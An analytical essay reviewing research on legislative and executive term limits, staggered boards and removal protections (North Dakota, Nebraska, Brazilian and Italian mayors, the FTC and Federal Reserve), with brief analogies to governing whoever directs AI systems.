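*Testing the Limit* (Butcher 2020), a dissertation on the states with term limits, traces the movement to voters' anger at politicians they disliked but could not seem to remove. Corruption scandals in states such as Arizona and California, with FBI raids and prosecutions, made the anger worse. National polls at the time found that 75 to 80 percent of people supported limits.

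Supporters expected term limits to open up seats that incumbents had held for decades, making elections more competitive and bringing in more women, minorities and younger people. Paul Jacob, who ran the campaign group U.S. Term Limits, said people also wanted a legislature of ordinary citizens instead of career politicians. Republicans, who made up most of the movement's supporters, also had a partisan motive, because Democrats had long controlled many legislatures and Republicans stood to gain if long-serving members had to leave.

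Supporters argued that term limits would reduce corruption by weakening what political scientists call the iron triangle, a lasting alliance of legislators, interest groups and government agencies that trade favours at the public's expense. If the legislators kept changing, the interest groups and agencies would have to keep building new relationships. Governments rotate customs officers for much the same reason.

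Supporters of term limits expected turnover to weaken lobbyists, but sceptics predicted the opposite. Butcher describes studies from before the limits took effect which warned that members with little time to learn the job would give governors and interest groups a chance to gain influence.

Both predictions are reasonable, because lobbyists can have influence for different reasons. A lobbyist who has spent ten years winning a committee chairman's trust loses that influence when the chairman leaves. But one who knows how the state's insurance law works, and why an earlier committee wrote it that way, becomes more useful when no member remembers.

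Under an eight-year limit, if every member serves all eight years and replacements arrive evenly, the average member at any moment has four years' experience. Agency officials with 24-year careers would average 12 years on the same assumption. Without the limit, legislators who stayed for 16 years would average eight. The limit makes less difference in a chamber where most members already left within eight years.

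### Comparing states

States adopted term limits in different years. The limits first forced members out in 1996 in the earliest states and in 2006 in Nebraska, and most states have never had limits. Researchers can therefore compare what changed in a state when its limits took effect with what changed in other states in the same years.

Suppose legislatures with term limits altered 8 percent of the governor's budget before the limits took effect and 5 percent afterwards, while the figure in states without limits fell from 8 to 7 percent. The best estimate is that limits caused two of the three percentage points of decline. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all three to limits.

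The method assumes that states with and without term limits would otherwise have changed in the same way, which may not be true. Most of the limits came from citizens' initiatives, which only about half the states allow, and voters angry enough to limit their legislature may also have been changing its politics in other ways. There are also few cases to compare, and their rules differ. Even so, this is far better evidence than the single histories of Athens or Venice.

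### The members themselves

*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi, Powell and colleagues, 2006) used a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states and found that term limits had virtually no effect on the demographics or political views of the people who won office. This disappointed supporters, who had hoped term limits would change who wins, because opening up a seat doesn't change who has the money, contacts and free time to run for it.

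The survey found that members under limits said they paid less attention to the people in their own districts and more to other concerns. Carey and colleagues called this a "Burkean shift", after Edmund Burke, who thought a representative owes voters his judgement and not just his obedience. The change would appeal to people who think legislators chase too many favours for their districts, but not to those who think fear of the voters keeps politicians honest.

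*How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2022) follows about 6,000 legislators in states with term limits as they lose the chance to run again, using records of roughly 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes. Members who could no longer seek re-election sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. There was little sign that they changed their political positions.

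Legislators in their last term seem to do less work, as Hamilton expected, but they don't seem to start voting for things their voters never wanted. Records of bills and votes can't show whether they also take more bribes or arrange better jobs for themselves. Barro's model, in which an official takes as much as he can before leaving, fits a mayor or governor who controls spending better than a legislator with one vote among a hundred.

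### Did power move to the people who stay?

Much of the evidence on how term limits affect influence comes from asking legislators and lobbyists who has it. Their answers are useful because they see deals that leave no record, but a member who resents the limits may be too quick to believe that they have damaged the legislature. Budgets and recorded votes don't depend on anyone's memory, though they can be hard to interpret.

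Governors seem to have gained power under term limits. Legislators surveyed by Carey and colleagues reported that governors and their agencies had more influence over what the legislature produced in states with limits. In most states the governor proposes a budget and the legislature then changes it, so the size of the changes gives some idea of how well the legislature can resist the governor. Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) found that legislatures made smaller changes to governors' budgets once limits had taken effect.

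A legislature that makes only small changes to the governor's budget isn't always weak. It may agree with the governor, for instance because the same party controls both branches, or the governor may have asked for less because he expected resistance. Comparing the same states before and after term limits, and with other states, partly solves this problem. Together with the survey, the budget evidence makes it unlikely that members only imagined their loss of power.

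It is less certain that the loss lasted. Kousser was writing when limits were new and many chambers had recently lost most of their veterans within an election or two. Some fifteen years later, Butcher interviewed 101 legislators, gathered data on 17 states, and concluded that limits had changed legislatures but that the legislatures had largely adapted. Garty and colleagues describe adjustments that states with limits have made, such as better training for new members and earlier preparation for leadership.

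Agencies gained mainly because they know more than the people who are supposed to check them. In a summary of earlier research, Garty and colleagues report that knowledge of how past decisions were made often shifts from the legislature to the agencies, whose staff stay longer. They also report that legislators found it harder to follow whether the laws they had passed were working. North Dakota's legislature normally meets every second year, so a member who serves the full eight years in one chamber gets four regular sessions. If he votes for a new programme in his second session and the first results take four years, he sees them in his last session and can do little about them.

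Sarbaugh-Thompson, Strate and colleagues (2010), in *Legislators and Administrators*, interviewed Michigan legislators from before and after term limits took effect and found that supervision of agencies suffered. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants limits to reduce corruption, because a limit can end an old alliance between a committee chairman and an agency but may also leave the agency with nobody watching it who knows where to look.

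A legislature can hire more staff to make up for its members' lost experience, and many people would rather that new members learned from staff, who work for them, than from lobbyists. But staff also come to know more than the members they advise. In North Dakota, staff drafted more than 3,144 bills, amendments and other documents for the 2023 session, and legislators had complained of duplicate bills. Drafts stay confidential until a member introduces them, so drafting staff could know that two members were working on the same idea when neither member did.

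Carey and colleagues found that term limits weakened majority party leaders and committee chairs, and Garty and colleagues note that leadership posts in states with limits often change hands every two years. A speaker, who presides over a chamber and usually leads its majority, cannot promise or threaten much if everyone knows when the speaker will leave. However, inexperienced members may need more guidance from their party on how to vote. Olson and Rogowski (2020), in *Legislative Term Limits and Polarization*, found that limits increased the distance between the parties' voting records. Limits may therefore have strengthened parties even though they weakened party leaders.

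*Institutional Change in American Politics*, edited by Kurtz, Cain and Niemi (2007), presents a joint study of six states with term limits and three without. Its findings on lobbyists were mixed. Lobbyists had to work harder to get to know new members, and established lobbyists lost some of the advantage that old friendships had given them. Garty and colleagues conclude that lobbyists tend to keep their influence and in some cases increase it, a weaker claim than sceptics made in the 1990s. Most of the evidence on lobbyists is opinion, so it can't show how much they gained. It does suggest that supporters of term limits were partly right about friendships and that sceptics were partly right about knowledge.

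None of these studies involved AI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Suppose that AI systems do the work of an organisation's permanent staff, and that its human leaders change every two years. Each new leader would have to ask the systems what earlier leaders decided and why, much as a new legislator asks an agency. Turnover might then strengthen the people who can alter the systems' instructions or the records the systems draw on. If those people have no term limits, short terms for everyone else could make it harder to catch any of them who became corrupt.

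### What North Dakotans expect

The most recent official study of term limits, which Garty and colleagues finished in April 2026, covers North Dakota and records mostly what people expect to happen. Voters there approved the limits in November 2022 with 63 percent in favour. The limits will affect an estimated 34 percent of sitting legislators in 2028 and 51 percent in 2030, so when the consultants asked people about the limits in late 2025 and early 2026, nobody had yet seen how the legislature worked under them.

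Of the 141 legislators, 86 answered the survey. The survey, interviews and earlier research contributed to a list of concerns about lost experience, influence passing to staff and outsiders, heavier workloads, frequent changes of leader, and difficulty finding good candidates. These concerns match findings from other states, but the match is weak confirmation because the consultants used those findings to write the survey questions. Much of the research also dates from the 1990s and 2000s, before legislatures had time to adapt.

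People involved in the study also had an interest in its findings. The legislature commissioned it, and in the same 2025 session voted to ask the public to loosen the limits. One of the consultants was a former state senator. The discussion groups included about 40 people from trade associations and membership organisations, many of which employ lobbyists. Their concerns may still be right, and lobbyists see a legislature unusually closely, but the study is more useful as a list of problems to prepare for than as a measure of how serious those problems will be.

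The public mostly disagreed with the legislators. In a January 2026 survey of 600 North Dakotans, 84 percent supported legislative term limits at the start and 80 percent at the end. Some respondents may have had members of Congress in mind, because 40 percent wrongly believed the state's measure also covered them and another 30 percent were unsure. But 59 percent knew the measure applied to state legislators.

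North Dakota's legislators had already prepared for some of the expected loss of experience. The state has one of the smallest legislative staffs in the country, and in 2025 they approved a plan to add 25 staff members in each of two successive two-year budget periods. The added staff should help new members, but will also enlarge the group that stays when term-limited members leave.

### When legislators try to loosen their own limits

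Legislators in two states have recently tried to get longer terms, and the results show how much a term limit depends on who can change it.

| Year and state | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, Nebraska | Two consecutive four-year terms | Passed with 55.8% |
| 2012, Nebraska | Three consecutive terms instead of two | Failed, with about 65% against |
| 2022, North Dakota | Eight years in each chamber | Passed with 63% |
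| 2026, Nebraska | Three consecutive terms instead of two | Failed, with about 81% against in a partial count |
| 2026, North Dakota | Up to 16 years in either chamber | No vote, because the state supreme court blocked it |

North Dakota's 2022 measure included an unusual safeguard that barred the legislature from proposing changes to the limits, so that only citizens could propose them, by collecting signatures for an initiative. The legislators' 2025 resolution would have doubled the limit and repealed the safeguard. Two members of the committee behind the 2022 measure sued, and U.S. Term Limits paid for the case, according to *North Dakota Supreme Court tosses ballot measure, finding term limits proposal unconstitutional* (Dalrymple and Achterling, 2026).

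The legislature's lawyers argued that the court should not interfere before the public had voted, since voters might reject the change anyway. In June 2026, Chief Justice Fair McEvers replied for a unanimous court in *Bjerke, et al. v. North Dakota Legislative Assembly, et al* (2026) that the case was about whether this proposal could go on the ballot, not whether longer terms would be constitutional. The court held that it could decide that question as easily before an election as after it. It declared the resolution void and barred the state from putting it to voters that November.

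Under this safeguard, North Dakotans can still loosen the limits by initiative, but legislators, whose careers depend on the rule, can't start the process. Idaho and Utah had nothing like it, and their legislatures were able to repeal their limits themselves.

Nebraska's legislators voted 39 to 10 to ask voters for a third term. Voters rejected the proposal on 3 November 2026, as Wendling reports in *Election 2026 by the numbers in Nebraska* (2026). At 10 p.m. on election night, the unofficial count was 290,202 against and 69,100 in favour, according to NewsBreak's *Nebraska voters soundly reject proposal to extend legislative term limits*. Those votes were a little under half of the 752,061 ballots cast, a total given in Cohen's *Nebraska voters rejected two measures to legalize online sports betting*, so the final share against may differ from the 81 percent in the table.

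Nebraska's vote is better evidence of what people want than a survey, because voters were deciding on an actual change and had lived with the limits for twenty years. It isn't evidence that limits work, since voters can easily see that a senator has left but are much less likely to notice that an agency has gone unsupervised. Legislators see more of these problems, but they also want to keep their seats, and an outsider can't easily tell whether concern about the problems or self-interest produced the 39 votes.

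North Dakotans did vote that day on Measure 1, which would have required 60 percent of the vote to pass future constitutional measures and so made the limits harder to change in either direction. Unofficial results showed it heading for defeat, with 56.2 percent against (Minot Daily News, *Constitutional measures headed for defeat*, 2026).

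## Term limits on mayors, governors and presidents

The last-term effect should matter more for mayors and governors than for legislators, but the findings of the two best studies of mayors seem to conflict on whether term limits help. In Brazil, mayors who could not run again stole more, while in Italy, mayors who had been in office longer got worse deals for their towns.

### Brazilian mayors in their last term

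Since 1997, Brazilian mayors have been able to serve two terms in a row. In May 2003 the federal government began auditing how towns chosen by lottery spent federal money. Officials drew the towns alongside the national lottery and invited the press and political parties to watch. Then 10 to 15 auditors spent about a week in each town, checking accounts, inspecting public works and hearing complaints.

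Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, read audit reports on 476 towns and added up the money lost to rigged contracts, theft and overcharging. The losses came to 5.5 percent of the audited funds under the 270 first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under the 206 second-term mayors. The gap was 2.7 percentage points after they adjusted for differences among the towns and among the mayors.

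The lottery that chose which towns to audit did not determine which mayors were in their last term. Second-term mayors had already won re-election, so they might have been abler politicians or had more time to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared towns where the incumbent had narrowly won re-election with towns where he had narrowly lost. The gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, though these estimates are less precise because they cover only 328 towns. When they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who had held the office some years before, the gap was 3.8 points. They still could not completely rule out that mayors learn to be corrupt.

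The prospect of re-election deterred only the violations that voters could see. Auditors also recorded less visible ones, such as inviting too few bidders for a project that the town still built, or spending health money on teachers' salaries. First-term mayors committed these as often as second-term mayors did. Many of the orders that a principal gives to an AI system would be even harder for outsiders to see.

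In towns with no local radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors stole almost 10 percentage points more than first-term mayors, compared with 1.4 points in towns that had one. Ferraz and Finan suggest that a corrupt mayor has less reason to behave well in his first term if the press is likely to expose him anyway, so he steals at once and loses the election, and the mayors who reach a second term are more honest. Consistent with this, first-term mayors stole more in towns with local media, while second-term mayors stole less.

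Like the audits in Athens, these audits may restrain an official in his last term, because he can still be prosecuted. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, a later study of the same programme, estimates that they reduced corruption by 567,135 reais per town per year.

### Italian mayors who stayed longer

Italian towns have to put public works out to tender. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, by Coviello and Gagliarducci, covers 28,058 of these auctions between 2000 and 2005, each for work worth at least 150,000 euros. The town set a maximum price, and firms bid by offering a discount on it.

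Coviello and Gagliarducci also compared mayors who narrowly won another term with mayors who narrowly lost. After a narrow win, 11.5 percent fewer firms bid and the winning discount was 5.7 percent smaller. The largest share of contracts going to any one firm was about a quarter higher. The extra cost was small, about 3,400 euros on an average project of 540,000 euros.

A reform in March 1993 provided a second test. It limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had started earlier. A mayor first elected just before the reform could therefore serve two more terms, while one first elected just after it could serve only one more. Each additional term reduced the number of bidders by 16.7 percent and the discount by 9.9 percent.

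The researchers think that dishonest mayors and contractors need time to find each other. In a simple version of their model, a dishonest mayor deals with one new contractor each term. If one contractor in five is willing to pay bribes, the chance that the mayor has found a willing one is 20 percent in his first term, 36 percent by his second and 49 percent by his third.

Public works took about a month longer to finish for each extra term the mayor had served, which suggests that experienced mayors were not simply paying more for better builders. Towns with longer-serving mayors also generally paid more for standard goods, for which quality should matter less. The share of auctions run by the same municipal official rose with each term, which may be how a mayor influences them. Coviello and Gagliarducci had no direct evidence that any mayor took a bribe.

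### How both findings can be true

A term limit removes the reward for good conduct, but it also leaves less time for collusion to develop. The Brazilian study mainly measured the first effect and the Italian study the second. The right length for a limit depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose that all mayors serve as many terms as the law allows, and that they lose 5.5 percent of funds in a first term that can lead to re-election. The 1.9 extra points in the second term could come from the last-term effect, from collusion that grows by the same amount every term, or from both. If the last-term effect is L points and collusion adds g points per term, the average loss under a limit of n terms is

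5.5 + L/n + g(n − 1)/2

| How the 1.9 points divide | One term | Two terms | Four terms | Eight terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-term effect 1.8, collusion 0.1 | 7.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Last-term effect 1.4, collusion 0.5 | 6.9% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Last-term effect 0.9, collusion 1.0 | 6.4% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 9.1% |

All three rows fit what the auditors found under a two-term limit, but they imply very different limits. Ferraz and Finan acknowledge that they can't tell how mayors would behave in a third term. If the people who reappoint a principal can't see what he does with an AI system, a limit does little to weaken his incentives, which strengthens the case for a short term.

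The two studies disagree on the effect of the limit itself. Some Italian mayors in their second term could run again because their first had begun before the reform, so Coviello and Gagliarducci could separate the effect of a limit from the effect of long service. Among mayors who had served equally long, those who could not run again attracted about 10 percent more bidders, and local firms won less often.

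The researchers attribute this to the political careers that many of these mayors still had ahead of them. After reaching the limit, 46 percent won another post in the same town, such as councillor, and 6 percent won higher office. By contrast, only 12 percent of Brazil's second-term mayors won the office back in 2008, after the compulsory break. The Italian result fits Barro's suggestion that a later appointment can reward good conduct in a last term. It would be risky to rely on this to restrain someone about to give up control of a powerful AI system, because few later jobs would be worth as much to him.

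### What voters learn about governors

Evidence from US governors supports Smart and Sturm's point that a one-term limit stops voters from keeping the better officials. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Besley and Case studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again, and that state income fell when the limit applied. In the 1993 version of the paper, the Democratic Party also seemed to lose votes after such a governor's last term. A loss like that gives a party the kind of reason to discipline its members that Ferejohn had in mind.

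When Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect of term limits on taxes and spending had gradually disappeared. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, think the effect disappeared because the limits had changed. Most governors with term limits in the early post-war years could serve only one term, but nearly a third of the states later moved to a two-term limit.

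Suppose half of all newcomers in their model are competent. A competent governor always succeeds if he works hard and succeeds 70 percent of the time if he doesn't, while an incompetent one always fails. Under a one-term limit, nobody has a reason to work hard, so governors succeed 35 percent of the time. Under a two-term limit, if the reward of a second term is large enough, competent governors work hard in their first term, so half of all newcomers succeed. Voters re-elect only those who succeeded, so second-term governors are all competent and succeed 70 percent of the time, even though they no longer work hard.

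Because term-limit rules vary by state, Alt and colleagues could measure both effects. They measured the effect of incentives by comparing first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who couldn't. They measured the effect of selection and experience by comparing first-term and second-term governors who couldn't run again. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again and under those whom voters had already re-elected. The two effects were about the same size.

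These results are about economic management rather than theft, and not everyone would regard lower taxes and spending as better government. Brazilian voters had also re-elected their second-term mayors, but those mayors stole more than first-term mayors did. Re-election seems to select for competence better than for honesty, at least where voters know little about corruption.

### Presidents who don't leave

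The mayors and governors in these studies generally obeyed the limits, but many presidents try to avoid them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) found that about a third of the presidents who had reached the end of their permitted time since 2000 tried to stay in power. None openly ignored the constitution. Most of those who tried to stay proposed amending it, while others adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit, or handed the office to a loyal substitute.

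In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's allies gained control of the institutions that could change the limit on his re-election, and removed it through a court ruling and a constitutional amendment. In May 2021 his party's new majority in the legislature dismissed the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, which most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade, and Bukele won again in 2024. The constitution had required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, so that voters could intervene between the two votes. The legislature removed that requirement in January 2025. In July 2025 it voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election and lengthen the presidential term from five years to six.

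Other leaders have avoided term limits by changing office, restarting the count or abolishing the limit. In Togo, Faure Gnassingbé moved in May 2025 from the presidency to a new post as head of government, which has the real power and no term limit. In Ivory Coast, Alassane Ouattara won a fourth term in October 2025, after arguing that the 2016 constitution had reset the count. Uganda's parliament abolished its limit in 2005, and Yoweri Museveni, president since 1986, won a seventh term in January 2026.

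About a third of the attempts to evade term limits that Versteeg and her co-authors studied failed, mostly because of broad public resistance. Courts seldom stopped a president. The main exception was Colombia, where the Constitutional Court in 2010 blocked a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, and he accepted the ruling. In 2017, Bolivia's constitutional court allowed Evo Morales to run for a fourth term, even though voters had rejected the idea in a referendum. He resigned in 2019 after a disputed election, mass protests and a public call from the head of the armed forces to step down. The court later reversed its position, and he could not stand in the 2025 election.

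Rivals inside the ruling party can be just as important in defending a term limit. In Zambia in 2001, ministers and members of parliament from Frederick Chiluba's own party joined the campaign against a third term, and he gave up the attempt. Politicians who hope to succeed a president have a reason to defend the limit, because they lose their chance if he stays. In Burkina Faso, public protest stopped Blaise Compaoré from removing the limit in 2014. Crowds set fire to the parliament, the army did not save him, and he fled.

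Relying on armed forces to enforce term limits is dangerous because they can also take power themselves. In Burkina Faso, an army officer led the government that followed. In Honduras, soldiers removed Manuel Zelaya in 2009 after he pushed for a vote that opponents said was a step towards re-election. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court lifted the ban on re-election anyway, and the sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández, won a second term two years later.

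Limits held where people the president did not control were able and willing to refuse him after his term expired, including judges he had not appointed, colleagues who wanted his job, soldiers who would not fire on a crowd, and the crowds themselves. If Hadshar's forecast is right, many of these people would no longer be in the chain of command. A company that sets a term limit for whoever directs its AI systems would need to give someone else the practical means to end the director's access, and prevent the director from choosing that person.

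## Staggered terms: independence and entrenchment

In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's party dismissed all the judges in the constitutional chamber at once, and their replacements let him run for president again. Staggered terms should slow this kind of takeover, because the seats come up at different times and a leader has to stay in power for years to fill most of them. They also make a bad majority slower to remove.

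### How long it takes to win a majority

The president appoints the seven members of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with the Senate's approval. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), they serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause".

One term on the Federal Reserve's seven-member Board of Governors ends every two years, on 31 January of an even-numbered year. A president takes office in January of an odd-numbered year, so the first seat comes up after about a year and the second after about three. If every governor serves a full term, a one-term president fills two seats. A president who serves two consecutive terms fills four, but the fourth only about seven years after taking office. Governors who have served a full term can't be reappointed, so they have no reason to please the president in the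 hope of another.

Some companies divide their board into three classes and elect one class a year for a three-year term. On a nine-member board, a challenger who wins every contest has three seats after the first annual meeting and six after the second. Winning a majority therefore takes at least a year, and nearly two if he starts just after a meeting. If all nine directors had one-year terms, he could replace the whole board at a single meeting.

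### Delay for captors and for reformers

Staggering gives a body continuity. If the seven governors all serve full terms, their average experience is always between six and eight years. If all seven started and finished together, the average would climb from zero to 14 years and then drop back to zero, and after each change the new members would have to learn the job from the staff.

Staggering also prevents a single bad appointment round from capturing the body. Suppose one round in ten is corrupt. If one round fills all seven seats, the chance of a corrupt majority is 10 percent. If seven independent rounds fill one seat each, the chance is about 0.27 percent, the same as for a seven-member body drawn by lot from a pool that is 10 percent corrupt. The real protection is weaker because one president makes several appointments in a row, so the rounds aren't independent.

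The same delay protects a majority that has already gone wrong. The four governors chosen by a two-term president would keep their majority for about seven years after he left office, because the next three terms to end would belong to people he didn't appoint. By then voters might have replaced his party too.

Staggering is also a poor defence against someone who corrupts members after they take their seats. In a five-member body with five-year terms, suppose an attacker wins over one member a year. If all five members leave together, he has a majority for the last two years of each term and then must start again. If one member leaves each year and he always picks the newest, he gets a majority after three years and never loses it.

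### The dispute over company boards

Economists and lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about whether staggered boards are good for companies. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, examined hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000. A hostile bid is an attempt to buy a company against its board's wishes. The board can usually block one with a poison pill, a plan that lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if the bidder acquires more than a set percentage. The bidder then has to replace the directors with people who will cancel the plan, which can take two elections if the board is staggered.

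Bebchuk and his co-authors counted a staggered board as effective only if shareholders couldn't get around it, for example by removing directors mid-term or adding seats and filling them. No bidder in their sample won control of such a board through elections.

| Outcome of the hostile bid | Without an effective staggered board | With one |
|---|---|---|
| The company stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
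| The first bidder bought it | 34% | 14% |
| Another buyer bought it | 32% | 25% |

Over the nine months after a takeover bid, shareholders in companies with effective staggered boards earned 8 to 10 percent less than shareholders in other targets. Any gain in price from giving directors more time to bargain was too small to make up for the sales that fell through.

*How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?* (Cohen and Wang, 2013) relies on two court rulings from Air Products' attempt to buy its rival Airgas, which had a staggered board. After Air Products won three seats at one annual meeting, shareholders approved a bylaw that moved the next meeting up to only four months later. A Delaware court upheld the bylaw in October 2010, which made staggered boards easier to defeat, but the state's supreme court struck it down in November.

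How much the rulings mattered to a company depended on when it held its annual meeting. Cohen and Wang compared the share prices of companies that were more and less affected, and the movements suggested that investors thought staggered boards made companies less valuable. Amihud and Stoyanov (2017) replied that the effect was no longer statistically significant once they left out a few very small companies. Cohen and Wang answered that year that it survived a wide range of other tests.

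Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, followed companies from 1978 to 2015 as some adopted or dropped staggered boards. They found no sign that staggering reduced a company's value, and value rose at companies that innovated a lot or depended heavily on relationships with employees, customers or suppliers. They suggest that a staggered board makes a company's long-term promises more believable, because a new owner can't quickly take over and break them.

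Earlier researchers had often compared companies with and without staggered boards, and found that those with staggered boards were worth less. That comparison can mislead if struggling companies are more likely to stagger their boards. Suppose most companies are worth 1.3 times their assets, and a company worth 0.9 times its assets adopts a staggered board and rises to 1.0. The staggered board looks harmful next to other companies, but helpful next to the company's own past. Following a company over time can mislead too, because directors choose when to change the rules and may do so when they already expect things to improve.

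A Massachusetts law of 1990 avoided much of this problem by imposing staggered boards on companies incorporated in the state. Legislators passed it while BTR, a British conglomerate, was trying to buy Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer, so most of the companies affected had not asked for it. *Can staggered boards improve value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) found that the companies became more valuable and more profitable, invested more and produced more patents. The gains were concentrated in innovative companies, especially those under close scrutiny from Wall Street. This is better evidence that staggered boards caused the gains than a comparison of companies that chose whether to have them, but it comes from one law in one state, whose companies may have differed from others in the 1990s for other reasons.

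These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Bebchuk and his co-authors studied only companies that had already received a hostile bid, so they could not detect any benefit of staggered boards to companies before a bid or without one. If one company in twenty received a hostile bid each year, a 9 percent loss at those companies would average 0.45 percent across all companies, which a small gain elsewhere could outweigh. Cohen and Wang measured how investors reacted over a few days to a change in the length of the delay. The Cremers and Daines teams each measured company value over years.

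Share price is at best an indirect measure of how well a body guards against corruption, and none of these researchers tested whether directors with staggered terms were more honest. Their results show that staggering can hold off a determined outsider for a year or more, and that its value depends on whether the board or the outsider has the better plan. The same would apply to the trustees and directors of an AI company, where the outsider might be an investor who wants fewer safeguards or a reformer trying to remove a corrupted principal.

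### Members whom the president can dismiss

Bebchuk and his co-authors had good reason to exclude boards if shareholders could dismiss their directors mid-term. When someone can dismiss members at will and choose their successors, it hardly matters when their terms end. The US government provided a clear example in 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). If they all served full terms, a president would fill about three seats in four years. The law also allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

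In March 2025, two months after returning to office, Donald Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, leaving two Republicans. He did not accuse them of any of the three faults. The letters said only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners.

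The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The judges left open whether the same applies to some specialised courts and to lower officials.

The limit on party membership has been a weak substitute for protection against dismissal. In December 2026 only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, according to National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026), and the president's latest nominee would be the third Republican. The law stops him from adding a fourth, but he can keep the opposing party off the commission by leaving the other two seats empty.

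### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day it decided Slaughter's case, the Court ruled the other way, five to four, on a Federal Reserve governor. Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was firing Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038, because she might have made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the board. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Cook denies wrongdoing, and CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook* reports that prosecutors had not charged her with a crime.

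The Court held that Congress may protect the governors because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the early national banks, which were also independent of the president. In her dissent in Slaughter's case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

The government argued that the president alone could decide what counted as cause. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority that this would in effect let the president fire governors at will. If any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext, governors would take that into account when deciding how to vote. A president who can fire a board's members can therefore gain influence over it without firing anyone.

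The judges ruled only that Trump had failed to give Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and let her stay while her lawsuit continues in a lower court. They did not decide whether she had done anything wrong or whether the accusation, if true, would justify removing her. In October 2026 Trump opened a new inquiry into the same allegations and ordered a hearing at the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. He later moved the hearing to 14 December. Cook's lawyer has said Cook won't attend unless the White House changes the arrangements, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

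Removal for cause is meant to allow a proven wrongdoer to be removed before a staggered term ends, but it brings back the difficulty of judging individuals. The accuser may want to fill the seat, as a president usually does, so a neutral body has to check the evidence. More than a year after Trump first tried to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, no court has finally decided whether he had cause. That delay protects an innocent governor, but it would also have let a guilty one keep voting.

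Members whom nobody can dismiss may still lose their jobs if a leader can close the body. The Second Bank of the United States had 25 directors, and the president could appoint and remove only five of them. Andrew Jackson couldn't control the bank, so in 1832 he vetoed the bill to renew its charter, and the bank came to an end.

Congress could restore some independence to the other commissions without limiting the president's power to dismiss members. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission can act, or more than a bare majority to approve its decisions. The first rule would stop a president from running a commission with two loyal members, and would let the Senate block its work by refusing to confirm more. The second would usually require a vote from the other party. Either rule could leave a commission unable to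 act in an emergency, and neither would help much if the president could fire any member who voted against him.

### Members who leave early

Governors of the Federal Reserve rarely serve their full 14-year terms. If the board's seven governors leave at a steady rate, the number of seats a president fills in four years is 28 divided by the average number of years a governor serves.

| Average service | Seats filled in four years | Time needed to fill four seats |
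|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 2 | 8 years |
| 10 years | 2.8 | 5.7 years |
| 7 years | 4 | 4 years |
| 5 years | 5.6 | 2.9 years |

If governors serve seven years on average, a one-term president can choose a majority, which the 14-year term was supposed to prevent. A replacement serves only the rest of the unfinished term, so early departures don't change the official schedule, but they let the current president choose someone a later president would otherwise have chosen.

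Departures can also turn over a single seat quickly. One Federal Reserve Board seat had three holders in less than a year. Adriana Kugler resigned before her term ended on 31 January 2026, and Trump chose his economic adviser, Stephen Miran, to fill the seat from September 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *Miran resigns from Federal Reserve Board* (2026) reports that Miran stayed on after the term expired and resigned in May 2026 to make way for the new chairman, Kevin Warsh. Kugler's resignation brought Trump's appointment forward by only a few months, since he would have filled the seat in 2026 anyway.

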